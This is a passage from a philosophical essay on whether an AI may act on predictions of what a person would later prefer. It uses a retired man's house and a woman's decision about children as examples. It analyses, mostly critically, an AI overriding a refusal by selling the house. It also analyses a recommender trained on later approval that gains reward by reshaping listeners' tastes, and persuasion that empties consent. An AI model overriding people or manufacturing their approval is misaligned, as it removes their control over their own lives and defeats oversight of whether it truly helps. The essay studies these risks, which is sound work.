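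Economists and philosophers have long faced this difficulty when comparing the well-being of different people. Rosati notes that Allan Gibbard defended a nineteenth-century view, found in Sidgwick, that the difficulty arises just as much within one person's life. crazy88 and the co-author mention the problem in a note on "too many voices". One reader of their essay asked why a parliament should be acceptable for comparing a person's selves when people do not accept it as a final answer for comparing different people. A person's selves share a childhood and perhaps a temperament, which may make their ratings easier to compare. But a self who became a mother and a self who never wanted children can differ more in what they care about than two strangers who both have toddlers.

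### Attempts to fix the scale

The AI could stretch every member's ratings to run from 0 for its worst option to 10 for its best. With only two options, each member would give 10 to its favourite and 0 to the other, so the result would be another tie. Adding the commune breaks the tie, but the winner then depends on how self 1 rates the commune, which neither member wants to join. If both members rate the commune at 0, parenthood gets 7.5 from self 1 and 10 from self 2, and wins by 17.5 to 15.7. If self 1 instead rates the commune at 5, its stretched rating for parenthood falls to 3.3, and childlessness wins by 15.7 to 13.3, even though self 1 still gives parenthood 6 and childlessness 8 on the original scale.

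The AI could instead measure how strongly each simulated self reacts, for example by its stress when it loses a vote. This would favour excitable selves over calm ones, and someone can want a child very much without getting upset about it. The AI could also ask the selves to agree on what a 10 means, but selves who have led different lives might disagree about what counts as a very good life.

The woman's present self could choose the scale. She might reasonably decide that her possible selves count equally, or that a self who loves her daughter should count for more because losing the daughter would hurt so much. But the result would then depend on a judgment she made without having had either experience, and the parliament was supposed to make such judgments unnecessary. At the least, the AI should tell her that parenthood wins only if w is below 1.5.

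### Choosing the members

The outcome also depends on which simulated selves get seats in the parliament. Suppose that each votes for the life it has lived, and that the woman, as she is now, has a 90 per cent chance of never having a child. If the AI fills 100 seats by simulating her future at random, about 90 members will be childless and they will win easily. Most of her simulated futures have no children because she does not want them at the moment, so the vote only reflects her current preference.

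The AI could give each kind of life the same number of seats instead, but it would have to decide what the kinds are. If they are "no children" and "children", the vote is tied. If they are "no children", "one child", "two children" and "three children", the parents have three quarters of the seats. Someone who wanted the childless lives to have the majority could divide them by career instead.

crazy88 and the co-author give a more dramatic example. If most of the lives a person could lead would drive them insane, choosing members at random could produce "a vote by the mad". The AI would have to exclude some selves, and for that it needs a standard. Excluding a self that hears voices telling it how to vote is easy to justify. A self that has joined a strict religious order and now regards everything else as worthless is a much harder case, because the person's other selves might think it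 mad while it thinks the same of them.

No member has lived all the lives, either. If people can judge only lives they have experienced, each member may overrate or underrate parts of its own life because it has nothing to compare them with. crazy88 and the co-author accept this but think it may not matter if the members together know enough to produce a good result.

A flawed parliament would be good enough for some questions. If 97 of 100 selves said that the woman should stop smoking, whichever way the AI chose them, the scale and the selection would hardly matter. The AI could run the vote with different scales and members, and report a result only if it stayed the same. The result would probably change if the question were whether she should have a child.

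### Many ways to idealize the same person

Even if the AI could settle who votes and how much each vote counts, it would still have to decide how to inform each self. The philosopher David Velleman pointed out in 1988 that nobody can know everything. A person who did would have a different psychology, and many different changes could produce such a person. To let the woman compare two whole lives, the AI might expand her memory, or it might weaken her emotions so that the memories did not overwhelm her. The version with the expanded memory might want a child, while the version with weaker emotions might not. Both would know everything, so the statement "if she knew everything, she would want a child" would be true of one and false of the other.

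Correcting a person's beliefs often rules out some options, but information also adds new ones. A man who wants to be a famous athlete may drop the idea once he knows how dull the training is. If he would love morris dancing once he tried it, that becomes an option, as does every other unfamiliar pursuit he would love. His idealized self may therefore have more good lives to choose from than he knew about.

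There can also be several ways to make someone's desires consistent. Suppose a man wants to look after his elderly parents and protect the forest where he grew up, but cannot fully do both. One ideal self takes a job with the forestry service and visits his parents on Sundays. Another blockades logging roads, spends years in prison, and thinks the first has abandoned the forest. The first, in turn, thinks the second has abandoned his family. Both are well informed, and each has consistent desires that developed from those of the same man.

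Choosing the ideal self most like the actual person raises two problems. First, the AI would have to measure likeness, perhaps by how many of his desires a self keeps or by how strong those desires are. A self that gives up one passionate desire and keeps ten mild ones is closer by the first measure than one that does the reverse, but may be further away by the second. Second, it is unclear why likeness should decide the matter. His present desires partly result from what he happens not to know, and the reason for idealizing him was that those desires might mislead him.

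Perhaps the AI should accept that some of these questions have no answer. A good definition of baldness does not have to classify every head, and a good theory of well-being may not have to rank every pair of lives. If some acceptable ways of idealizing the woman favour having a child and others favour not having one, perhaps neither life is better for her. The AI could still say confidently that she should not drink bleach, because every informed version of her agrees. But it should not report that 60 per cent of her ideal selves want a child as if this were the probability that she should have one, because the percentage depends on how the AI decides to count those selves.

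Some philosophers would let the actual person choose which ideal self to listen to, because she can only really occupy her own point of view. Deciding what to do with her life would then partly mean deciding who to become. An AI could help a woman decide whether to have a child by describing several informed versions of her and explaining what each cares about. But if she values her freedom, she would probably trust the version that values it too, and that version would tell her not to have a child.

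## When a predicted preference may override a present one

Even a correct prediction of what someone would come to prefer does not settle what an AI may do about it. Suppose a retired man refuses to move to the town where his daughter lives. The AI that looks after his money and paperwork predicts that he would be glad of the move after a year there, and it is right. It could use the prediction in four ways:

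- tell him about it
- offer him a reversible trial, such as a month in a rented flat there while he keeps his house
- set a default, for instance by putting him on the waiting list for a flat and leaving him to take his name off
- act against his refusal by selling the house and booking a removal van

Telling Fred that he has asked for the wrong box is the mildest option, but it has a drawback for people who would rather find things out for themselves. Another option Yudkowsky lists is to let Fred make the mistake so that he chooses more carefully next time. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a LessWrong post, argues that people lose some of their curiosity if they no longer need to work out what they want.

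A trial gives both the man and the AI evidence. Suppose the AI puts the chance that he would be glad of the move at 60 per cent. Of the people who would be glad, 90 per cent enjoy the trial month, and 30 per cent of the others enjoy it too, because a month away feels like a holiday. If he enjoys it, the chance rises to 82 per cent, and if he doesn't, it falls to 18 per cent. This works only if he can go home afterwards as much the same man, so a month of heroin would not count as a trial.

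A default suits someone who has not decided, but once the man has refused, even putting his name on the list goes against his refusal in a small way.

### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky's 2004 essay has three measures of how shaky an extrapolation is, though he calls them ad hoc and expects to replace them. *Spread* is unpredictability, as when someone has a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when someone would not want the banana once they had it but would complain if they didn't get it. *Distance* depends on how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person's present self, and on how firm the steps leading to it are. At a short distance, the person would readily agree after an explanation. At a medium distance, they would need long education and argument to agree, but the wish would then seem obvious. At a long distance,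 they would find the wish incomprehensible.

The prediction has a lot of spread if the retired man's happiness in the new town depends on whether he happens to make a friend there. It is muddled if he would long for his house after moving but for his daughter if he stayed, because neither choice would satisfy him. The distance is short if he would change his mind on hearing that his daughter is about to retire too and would have time to see him.

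Yudkowsky would not let an ordinary friend extrapolate someone's preferences beyond what that person would readily agree to, because people are bad at it and too inclined to meddle in other people's lives "for their own good". He allows exceptions, such as parents with their children. The first reason would be weaker for an AI that extrapolated more accurately. The second concerns a tendency that humans evolved, but an AI could acquire a similar one from its training, so a developer would have to check for it.

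Yudkowsky does not apply the same rule to a powerful AI, which he compares to a genie. Fred might make a wish that would kill him, hear the genie's warning and angrily order it to obey. Yudkowsky thinks that giving Fred a genie that then obeys would be little better than shooting him. This does not mean that an AI may do whatever it predicts Fred will thank it for, because refusing a wish leaves Fred where he was, while selling a man's house changes his situation.

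Yudkowsky also gives more weight to a distant future self's warnings than to its demands. Suppose our unimaginably distant future selves will probably attach a huge value to cheesecake, for reasons we cannot understand. He thinks this may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but is probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes that exist. Preventing one narrow outcome leaves many more possibilities open than steering towards one does.

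That reasoning is sound, but it depends on what a warning rules out. "Don't stay in that house" is worded as a warning, but if the only alternative is the flat near his daughter, it amounts to telling him to move there. A warning not to have a child may be final for a woman of 44, while a woman of 25 would still have time to change her mind. An AI should therefore consider which options remain after it acts, however it words the advice.

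When an extrapolation is too spread out or muddled, Yudkowsky wants a young AI to leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut down in a controlled way, rather than guess. An AI advising one person could leave the question open and ask them again later.

### The authority of a hypothetical self

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that any hypothetical self, however knowledgeable, has authority over the actual one. He imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whose ideal world consists of light bouncing between tiny mirrored machines. This other self cannot explain the appeal beyond vaguely comparing it to abstract jazz. The actual Carlsmith could create that world or one full of happy puppies, and the other self tells him choosing the puppies would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith asks whether there is any fact about which of them is right.

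Carlsmith's doubt comes from the difficulty of saying which changes make a person more ideal. A novel might turn an altruist into an egoist without containing a single falsehood, a change the reader would call brainwashing beforehand but insight afterwards. Complete information does not settle which description is correct, because facts alone do not determine what to value for its own sake. The person's present opinions about how to improve themselves may conflict with one another, or the person may later regret them. Asking the improved self which improvements count is circular, since almost any process can produce someone who approves of it. Carlsmith concludes that a person has to choose which hypothetical selves to listen to. One of his friends was distressed by the thought that his ideal self might turn out like Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain. Carlsmith answers that the friend can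 reject such a self, because how he would turn out is one more fact for him to respond to.

One reply is that people's present wants, including the want to ignore better-informed advice, may rest on ignorance. In one of Carlsmith's examples, Alfred wants his new puppy to be happy and does not know that it is an unconscious robot. If Alfred could simply deny authority to a self who knew about the robot, he could never be wrong about the puppy, which is absurd. Carlsmith accepts that people can make mistakes about how to get what they already value. Alfred already wants to make a conscious animal happy, and that wish is why the informed self's knowledge matters.

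The same distinction applies to the retired man. If he refuses to move because he thinks he would be a burden to his daughter, and she is longing for him to come, he is mistaken by his own standards. But he may want to end his days in the house where he was married, and then being glad later that he moved would not show that his refusal was a mistake. An AI can tell him about this prediction in both cases, but only the first prediction gives him a reason that depends entirely on what he already wants.

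Carlsmith does not think people should ignore their hypothetical selves, and he takes it seriously when his own agree, even though they disagree about much else. Hardly any plausible improved version of him, for example, would want to spend his life eating bricks. A commenter on his argument added that people with uncertain values have the most to gain from deferring to such selves, while people with firm convictions could lose something they care about. The retired man could also authorise the AI in advance to go ahead with certain decisions whenever it is at least 95 per cent sure he would thank it. The AI would not be overriding him by following this instruction, but he would need to be able to withdraw it.

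### Refusal and attachment to the familiar

People sometimes refuse a new experience because they are used to the life they have. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick described a machine that could give people any experiences they liked, indistinguishable from real ones. He thought people would have reason not to plug in, because they want to do things and be a certain sort of person, not just experience doing so. In a later survey by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven, only 29 per cent of people said they would use Nozick's machine.

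Felipe De Brigard tested whether such refusals reflect a preference for the status quo by asking 72 American undergraduates to imagine that they were already in the machine and could disconnect. Of those told nothing about their real lives, 54 per cent wanted to leave, compared with 13 per cent of those told they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison and half of those told they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco. De Brigard attributed these results to status quo bias.

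The results support him only in part. If the students cared only about contact with reality, far more of them should have left, and if they cared only about keeping a familiar life, hardly any should have. Over half of those who knew nothing about their real lives left. The prison story shows that the quality of the alternative matters too. The samples were also small. If De Brigard divided the students equally, each group had 24 people, and the gap between 54 and 50 per cent is a single student.

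Hindriks and Douven also asked about pills, to avoid worries about wires and machines breaking down. They found that 53 per cent of people would accept an "experience pill" that provided the same kind of experiences, which suggests that some people had refused the machine because of the equipment. A "functioning pill" that improved people's abilities appealed to 89 per cent. This pill would also change their lives, so a general dislike of change cannot explain why so many more people accepted it.

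An AI could predict what the retired man would choose if he had already lived near his daughter for a year and were offered his old house back. If he would stay near her, his refusal to move now mostly reflects where he happens to live. But his predicted gladness after moving would come from the same attachment to the familiar, so the AI would have less reason to move him as well as less reason to respect his refusal. If he would go back to the house at once, he wants more than familiar surroundings. Attachment to the familiar is not always a bias, because a man can be fond of his garden even if he would have grown just as fond of another.

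### Giving later selves a share of the decision

If neither the present self nor the later self automatically takes priority, an AI could give weight to both. *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory I*, a blog post by the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, explains why the later self should count. Ordinary decision theory evaluates every option by a person's current values, which ignores the self who will live through the result.

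Pettigrew later wrote a book on this problem, after spending a long time trying to decide whether to adopt a child. In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, he explains that he proposed treating himself as a collective of selves with different values. The book recommends using a weighted average of what past, present and future selves value.

Suppose the man's present self scores refusing the move at 8 and accepting it at 3, while his later self scores refusing at 2 and accepting at 9. Let w be the later self's share of the weight. The two options score

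refuse: 8(1 − w) + 2w = 8 − 6w

accept: 3(1 − w) + 9w = 3 + 6w

Accepting wins when the weight w is greater than 5/12, or about 42 per cent. With equal weights, it wins by 6 to 5. The result therefore depends on the weight and on whether the two selves use the same scale. The AI cannot check whether they use the same scale by watching what they choose.

Pettigrew's earlier proposal, in *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory II* (2014), gives later selves more say over some values than others. He considers three cases, each about something 20 years away:

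- *Disney.* You love Disney's water parks, but you know that you will not care for them by the time you reach the front of a 20-year waiting list. Pettigrew says not to join, because only the self who goes to the park will get anything out of it.
- *Immigration.* You can choose your country's future immigration policy now, and you expect your liberal views to become illiberal. He says to choose the liberal policy, because you regard the later view as incorrect.
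- *Friendship.* You must decide now whether to move away in 20 years for your dream job. You currently prefer the job, but by then you will prefer to stay near a friend. He thinks both views matter, and that it matters how long you will hold each.

To get these answers, he divides the value of an outcome into three parts:

total value = O(now) + the sum of E(t) + the sum of M(t)

O is the value a person regards as objective, and only the present self's judgement of it counts. E is the value of things people care about even when they are not happening, such as friendships. M is the value of experiences that matter only while they last, such as an afternoon at a water park. Both sums run over every moment t from now to the end of the person's life.

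The retired man could have reasons of all three kinds. His later self is the authority on whether he would enjoy the sea air. Both selves' views count when it comes to his attachments to his house and his daughter. If he is staying because he promised his late wife that he would, his present view of the promise is decisive, even if he will later stop caring about it. This division seems useful, although people do not always know which of their values they regard as objective. A vegetarian, for example, may not know whether she thinks eating beef is wrong or just finds it disgusting.

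Adding up scores over the years gives lasting changes a lot of weight. Suppose the man expects to live 12 more years, and the self of each year counts equally. If his preferences will change whatever he does, moving has the higher total as long as they change within 7 years. But in his case they change only if he moves. If he stays, he will score the house at 8 every year, for a total of 96. If he moves and comes to like it after one year, the total is 3 + 11 × 9 = 102, so moving is still better. If it takes him two years, the totals are equal, and if it takes longer, he should stay. Leaving out the changed self, who would never exist if he stayed, therefore shortens the deadline from 7 years to 2.

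### Better off, as judged by themselves

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein faced a version of this problem in their work on nudges, such as reminders, warnings and default rules, which steer people's choices but leave them free to choose otherwise. They said that the aim of many nudges was to make people better off "as judged by themselves". Sunstein (2017) acknowledges in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* that this leaves open whether the judgement comes before or after the nudge.

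In the easy cases both judgements agree. Edna, a professor, thinks she should join her university's pension plan but has never got round to it. She is glad when the university starts enrolling everyone who doesn't opt out. Ted wishes he could stop smoking, and gruesome pictures on the packets make him quit. Sunstein thinks many people are like Ted. When he asked about 200 people online, 70 per cent agreed that they had some self-control issue. His question began by saying that many people believe they do, which may have made it easier to agree, but hardly anyone would deny that the problem is common.

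Jonathan is more like the retired man. He likes talking on his phone while driving until a set of vivid warnings changes his mind, and afterwards he cannot imagine why anyone would do it. In his case, Sunstein suggests asking directly whether the change improves his welfare. Driving without using a phone is safer, which is a reason to favor the change that doesn't depend on Jonathan's approval.

Mary's case shows why approval is not enough. Her employer automatically enrols her in a cheap Bronze health plan with limited cover, and she prefers it to the alternatives. If the employer had instead enrolled her in an expensive Gold plan, she would have preferred that. She is better off by her own judgement under either default, so an AI cannot use her judgement to choose between them. Hausman (2022) explains in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* that Thaler and Sunstein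 compare people's choices with those people's own "purified" preferences, but behavioural economists have found that people do not have a stable ranking of the alternatives. Even after correcting for Mary's errors, an AI may find that she has no preference between Bronze and Gold.

In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) extend the point to transformative experiences. If someone would be happy with their decision whether or not they had a child, the test has no unique answer. Paul and Sunstein suggest that a direct measure of welfare may supply one, despite serious questions about whether such different lives can be compared. Such a measure would help if parenthood left a particular woman exhausted and lonely for years, but less so if the two lives were about equally good in different ways.

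The test can still rule out some interventions. If Mary hated the Gold plan, her employer could not justify enrolling her in it by saying it was good for her. Sunstein also suggests finding out what informed people choose when they are required to choose. An AI could set Mary's default to the plan that people with her income and health usually pick after studying both. This is much less useful for parenthood, because people who choose to have children differ from those who refuse, even when both groups are well informed.

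Approval afterwards is also a weaker justification than it seems. In the discussion of *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, one reader imagined designing a paradise for dogs, making them immortal, more intelligent and free of any urge to dominate one another, and thought they probably wouldn't complain afterwards. Another reader warned that not complaining about something afterwards is different from willingly choosing it. An AI that needed only the absence of complaints could do many things to the retired man that he wouldn't have chosen, and he might not complain simply because he is polite.

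### The price of overriding someone

Whether an AI should act also depends on what happens if it is wrong. Suppose moving would be worth 10 to the man if the AI is right. If it is wrong, he loses 30, since he has given up his house. Being overridden costs him 5 either way, and staying put is worth 0. If p is the probability that the AI is right, moving him without asking is worth

10p − 30(1 − p) − 5 = 40p − 35

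Now suppose the AI only tells him, and that he would accept its advice half the time if it is right and a tenth of the time if it is wrong. Telling him is worth

0.5 × 10p − 0.1 × 30(1 − p) = 8p − 3

| Probability that the AI is right | 50% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling him | 1 | 3.4 | 4.2 | 5 |
| Moving him without asking | −15 | −3 | 1 | 5 |
| Moving him, if being overridden cost nothing | −10 | 2 | 6 | 10 |

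Moving him is never better than telling him. Even if the AI could not be wrong, the two would only be equally good, because the harm of overriding him would cancel the benefit of moving him when he would have rejected good advice. Without that harm, moving him would be better once p, the probability that the AI is right, exceeded 0.84. Telling him is worthwhile at a much lower probability, 0.375, because he can reject some of the AI's bad advice.

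If the man has not decided yet, a default falls between the two. Suppose he would leave it in place 80 per cent of the time if moving suited him, and 40 per cent of the time if it didn't, because he might not get round to opting out. The default is then worth 20p − 12. It does good on average when p is above 0.6, and is better than telling him when p is above 0.75. If opting out were harder, more unsuitable moves would go ahead, and the AI would need a higher p to justify the default.

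The AI could also tell him first and move him only if he refused. He refuses more often when the AI is wrong, so a refusal should make it less confident. An AI that was 90 per cent sure should be only 83 per cent sure after he refuses, which is too low to justify moving him if doing so causes a harm of 5. On these figures, an AI that was initially more than about 93 per cent sure would still do better by overriding him than by accepting his answer. This uncomfortable result assumes that overriding a considered refusal does no more harm than acting without asking. If the harm is 10 or more, as much as he could gain from the move, no degree of certainty is enough.

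The harm of overriding a person matters as much as the accuracy of the prediction, and that person is the best judge of the harm. They might not mind if the AI changed their electricity supplier but be appalled if it sold their house, even if they ended up happy with both changes.

Stopping someone can be easier to justify. If a man is about to drink what the AI thinks is bleach, knocking the glass away might save him from a loss of 1,000, while a mistake would waste a glass of water worth 1. With the same penalty of 5 and the same chances that he accepts a warning, knocking the glass away is better than warning him once the chance of bleach is above about 1.2 per cent. If the AI is wrong, he can easily pour another glass. He also doesn't want to drink bleach, so the AI is following a preference he already has, even though it overrides his decision.

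### When an AI produces the approval it predicts

In these calculations, the AI is right if the man is glad afterwards. An AI trained to be right in this sense could succeed by changing what makes people glad. The Center for Humane Technology's podcast episode with L. A. Paul, *Do You Want To Become A Vampire?*, applies her vampire example to social media and discusses whether to prioritize the preferences people have now or those they will have after becoming users.

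Suppose a company trains a music recommender by asking listeners after a month whether they are pleased with it, and strengthens whatever behaviour led to a yes. If the recommender plays what people already like, 70 per cent say yes. If it plays more and more of one band until they become devoted fans, 90 per cent do. Training will favour the second approach, even if nobody at the company wanted to change anyone's taste and the recommender has no aim of doing so. The score is

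score = how much the later self likes what the AI provides

and the AI can raise it by providing something better or by producing a later self who is easier to please. The company's figures look the same in both cases.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, give the similar example of YouTube recommendations turning a casual listener into an obsessed fan over a weekend. They propose treating a person's preferences as part of the situation that an AI's actions change, rather than as a fixed target. In the psychological research they review, people often come to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their original preference was weak or uncertain. This suggests that someone like Mary, who had no settled preference, would be the easiest person to satisfy by shaping what she wants.

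Developers may also miss the effect because of how they measure success. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, many papers on recommender systems assume that the item a user is most likely to engage with is the one they find most rewarding. If a system has gotten someone into the habit of checking it every ten minutes, developers who make this assumption will count the habit as a benefit.

Scoring the recommender by the listener's original tastes would remove the reward for changing them, but would also give no credit for real discoveries, like that of the man who had never heard music. Another option is to compare listeners with a randomly chosen group who hear a varied selection that nobody has tuned to win their approval. If that group also comes to love the band after hearing it a few times, the music is probably responsible. If only the people who heard it constantly become fans, repetition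 is the more likely cause. A company could run this comparison for songs, but not for parenthood.

Kanwal and Tran want changes in a person's values to remain coherent, grounded in knowledge, protected from manipulation and endorsed on reflection, and to leave the person more capable. The other conditions are needed because endorsement is easy to produce. The devoted fan may still be delighted after long reflection. A stricter version would also explain the result and the method to people beforehand and ask for their endorsement. A listener might agree to discover a new band but object to a system that wears down their resistance by playing it 40 times a week.

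An AI that only gives advice can also shape preferences. In another of Sunstein's examples, Thomas is unsure whether to have a risky operation. If his doctor recommends it and stresses how much he has to lose without it, he agrees to have it. If the doctor instead advises against it and stresses how much he has to lose by having it, he agrees not to. Thomas makes his own decision either way, but his agreement is very weak evidence of which choice is better for him.

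The retired man is better off being told than being moved only because he can turn down bad advice. Suppose the AI becomes so persuasive that he accepts 90 per cent of the time, whether it is right or wrong. Telling him is then worth

0.9 × 10p − 0.9 × 30(1 − p) = 36p − 27

If the AI is 70 per cent likely to be right, persuasive advice leaves him 1.8 worse off on average, whereas the original advice left him 2.6 better off. He has almost completely stopped filtering out the AI's mistakes, so it is in effect making the decision. The AI could check for this by arguing equally strongly for moving and for staying, and seeing whether his answer changes with the order. It should also tell him how it predicts he would feel if he stayed. If he would be glad he stayed too, leaving that out would make moving sound like the only choice he would not regret.
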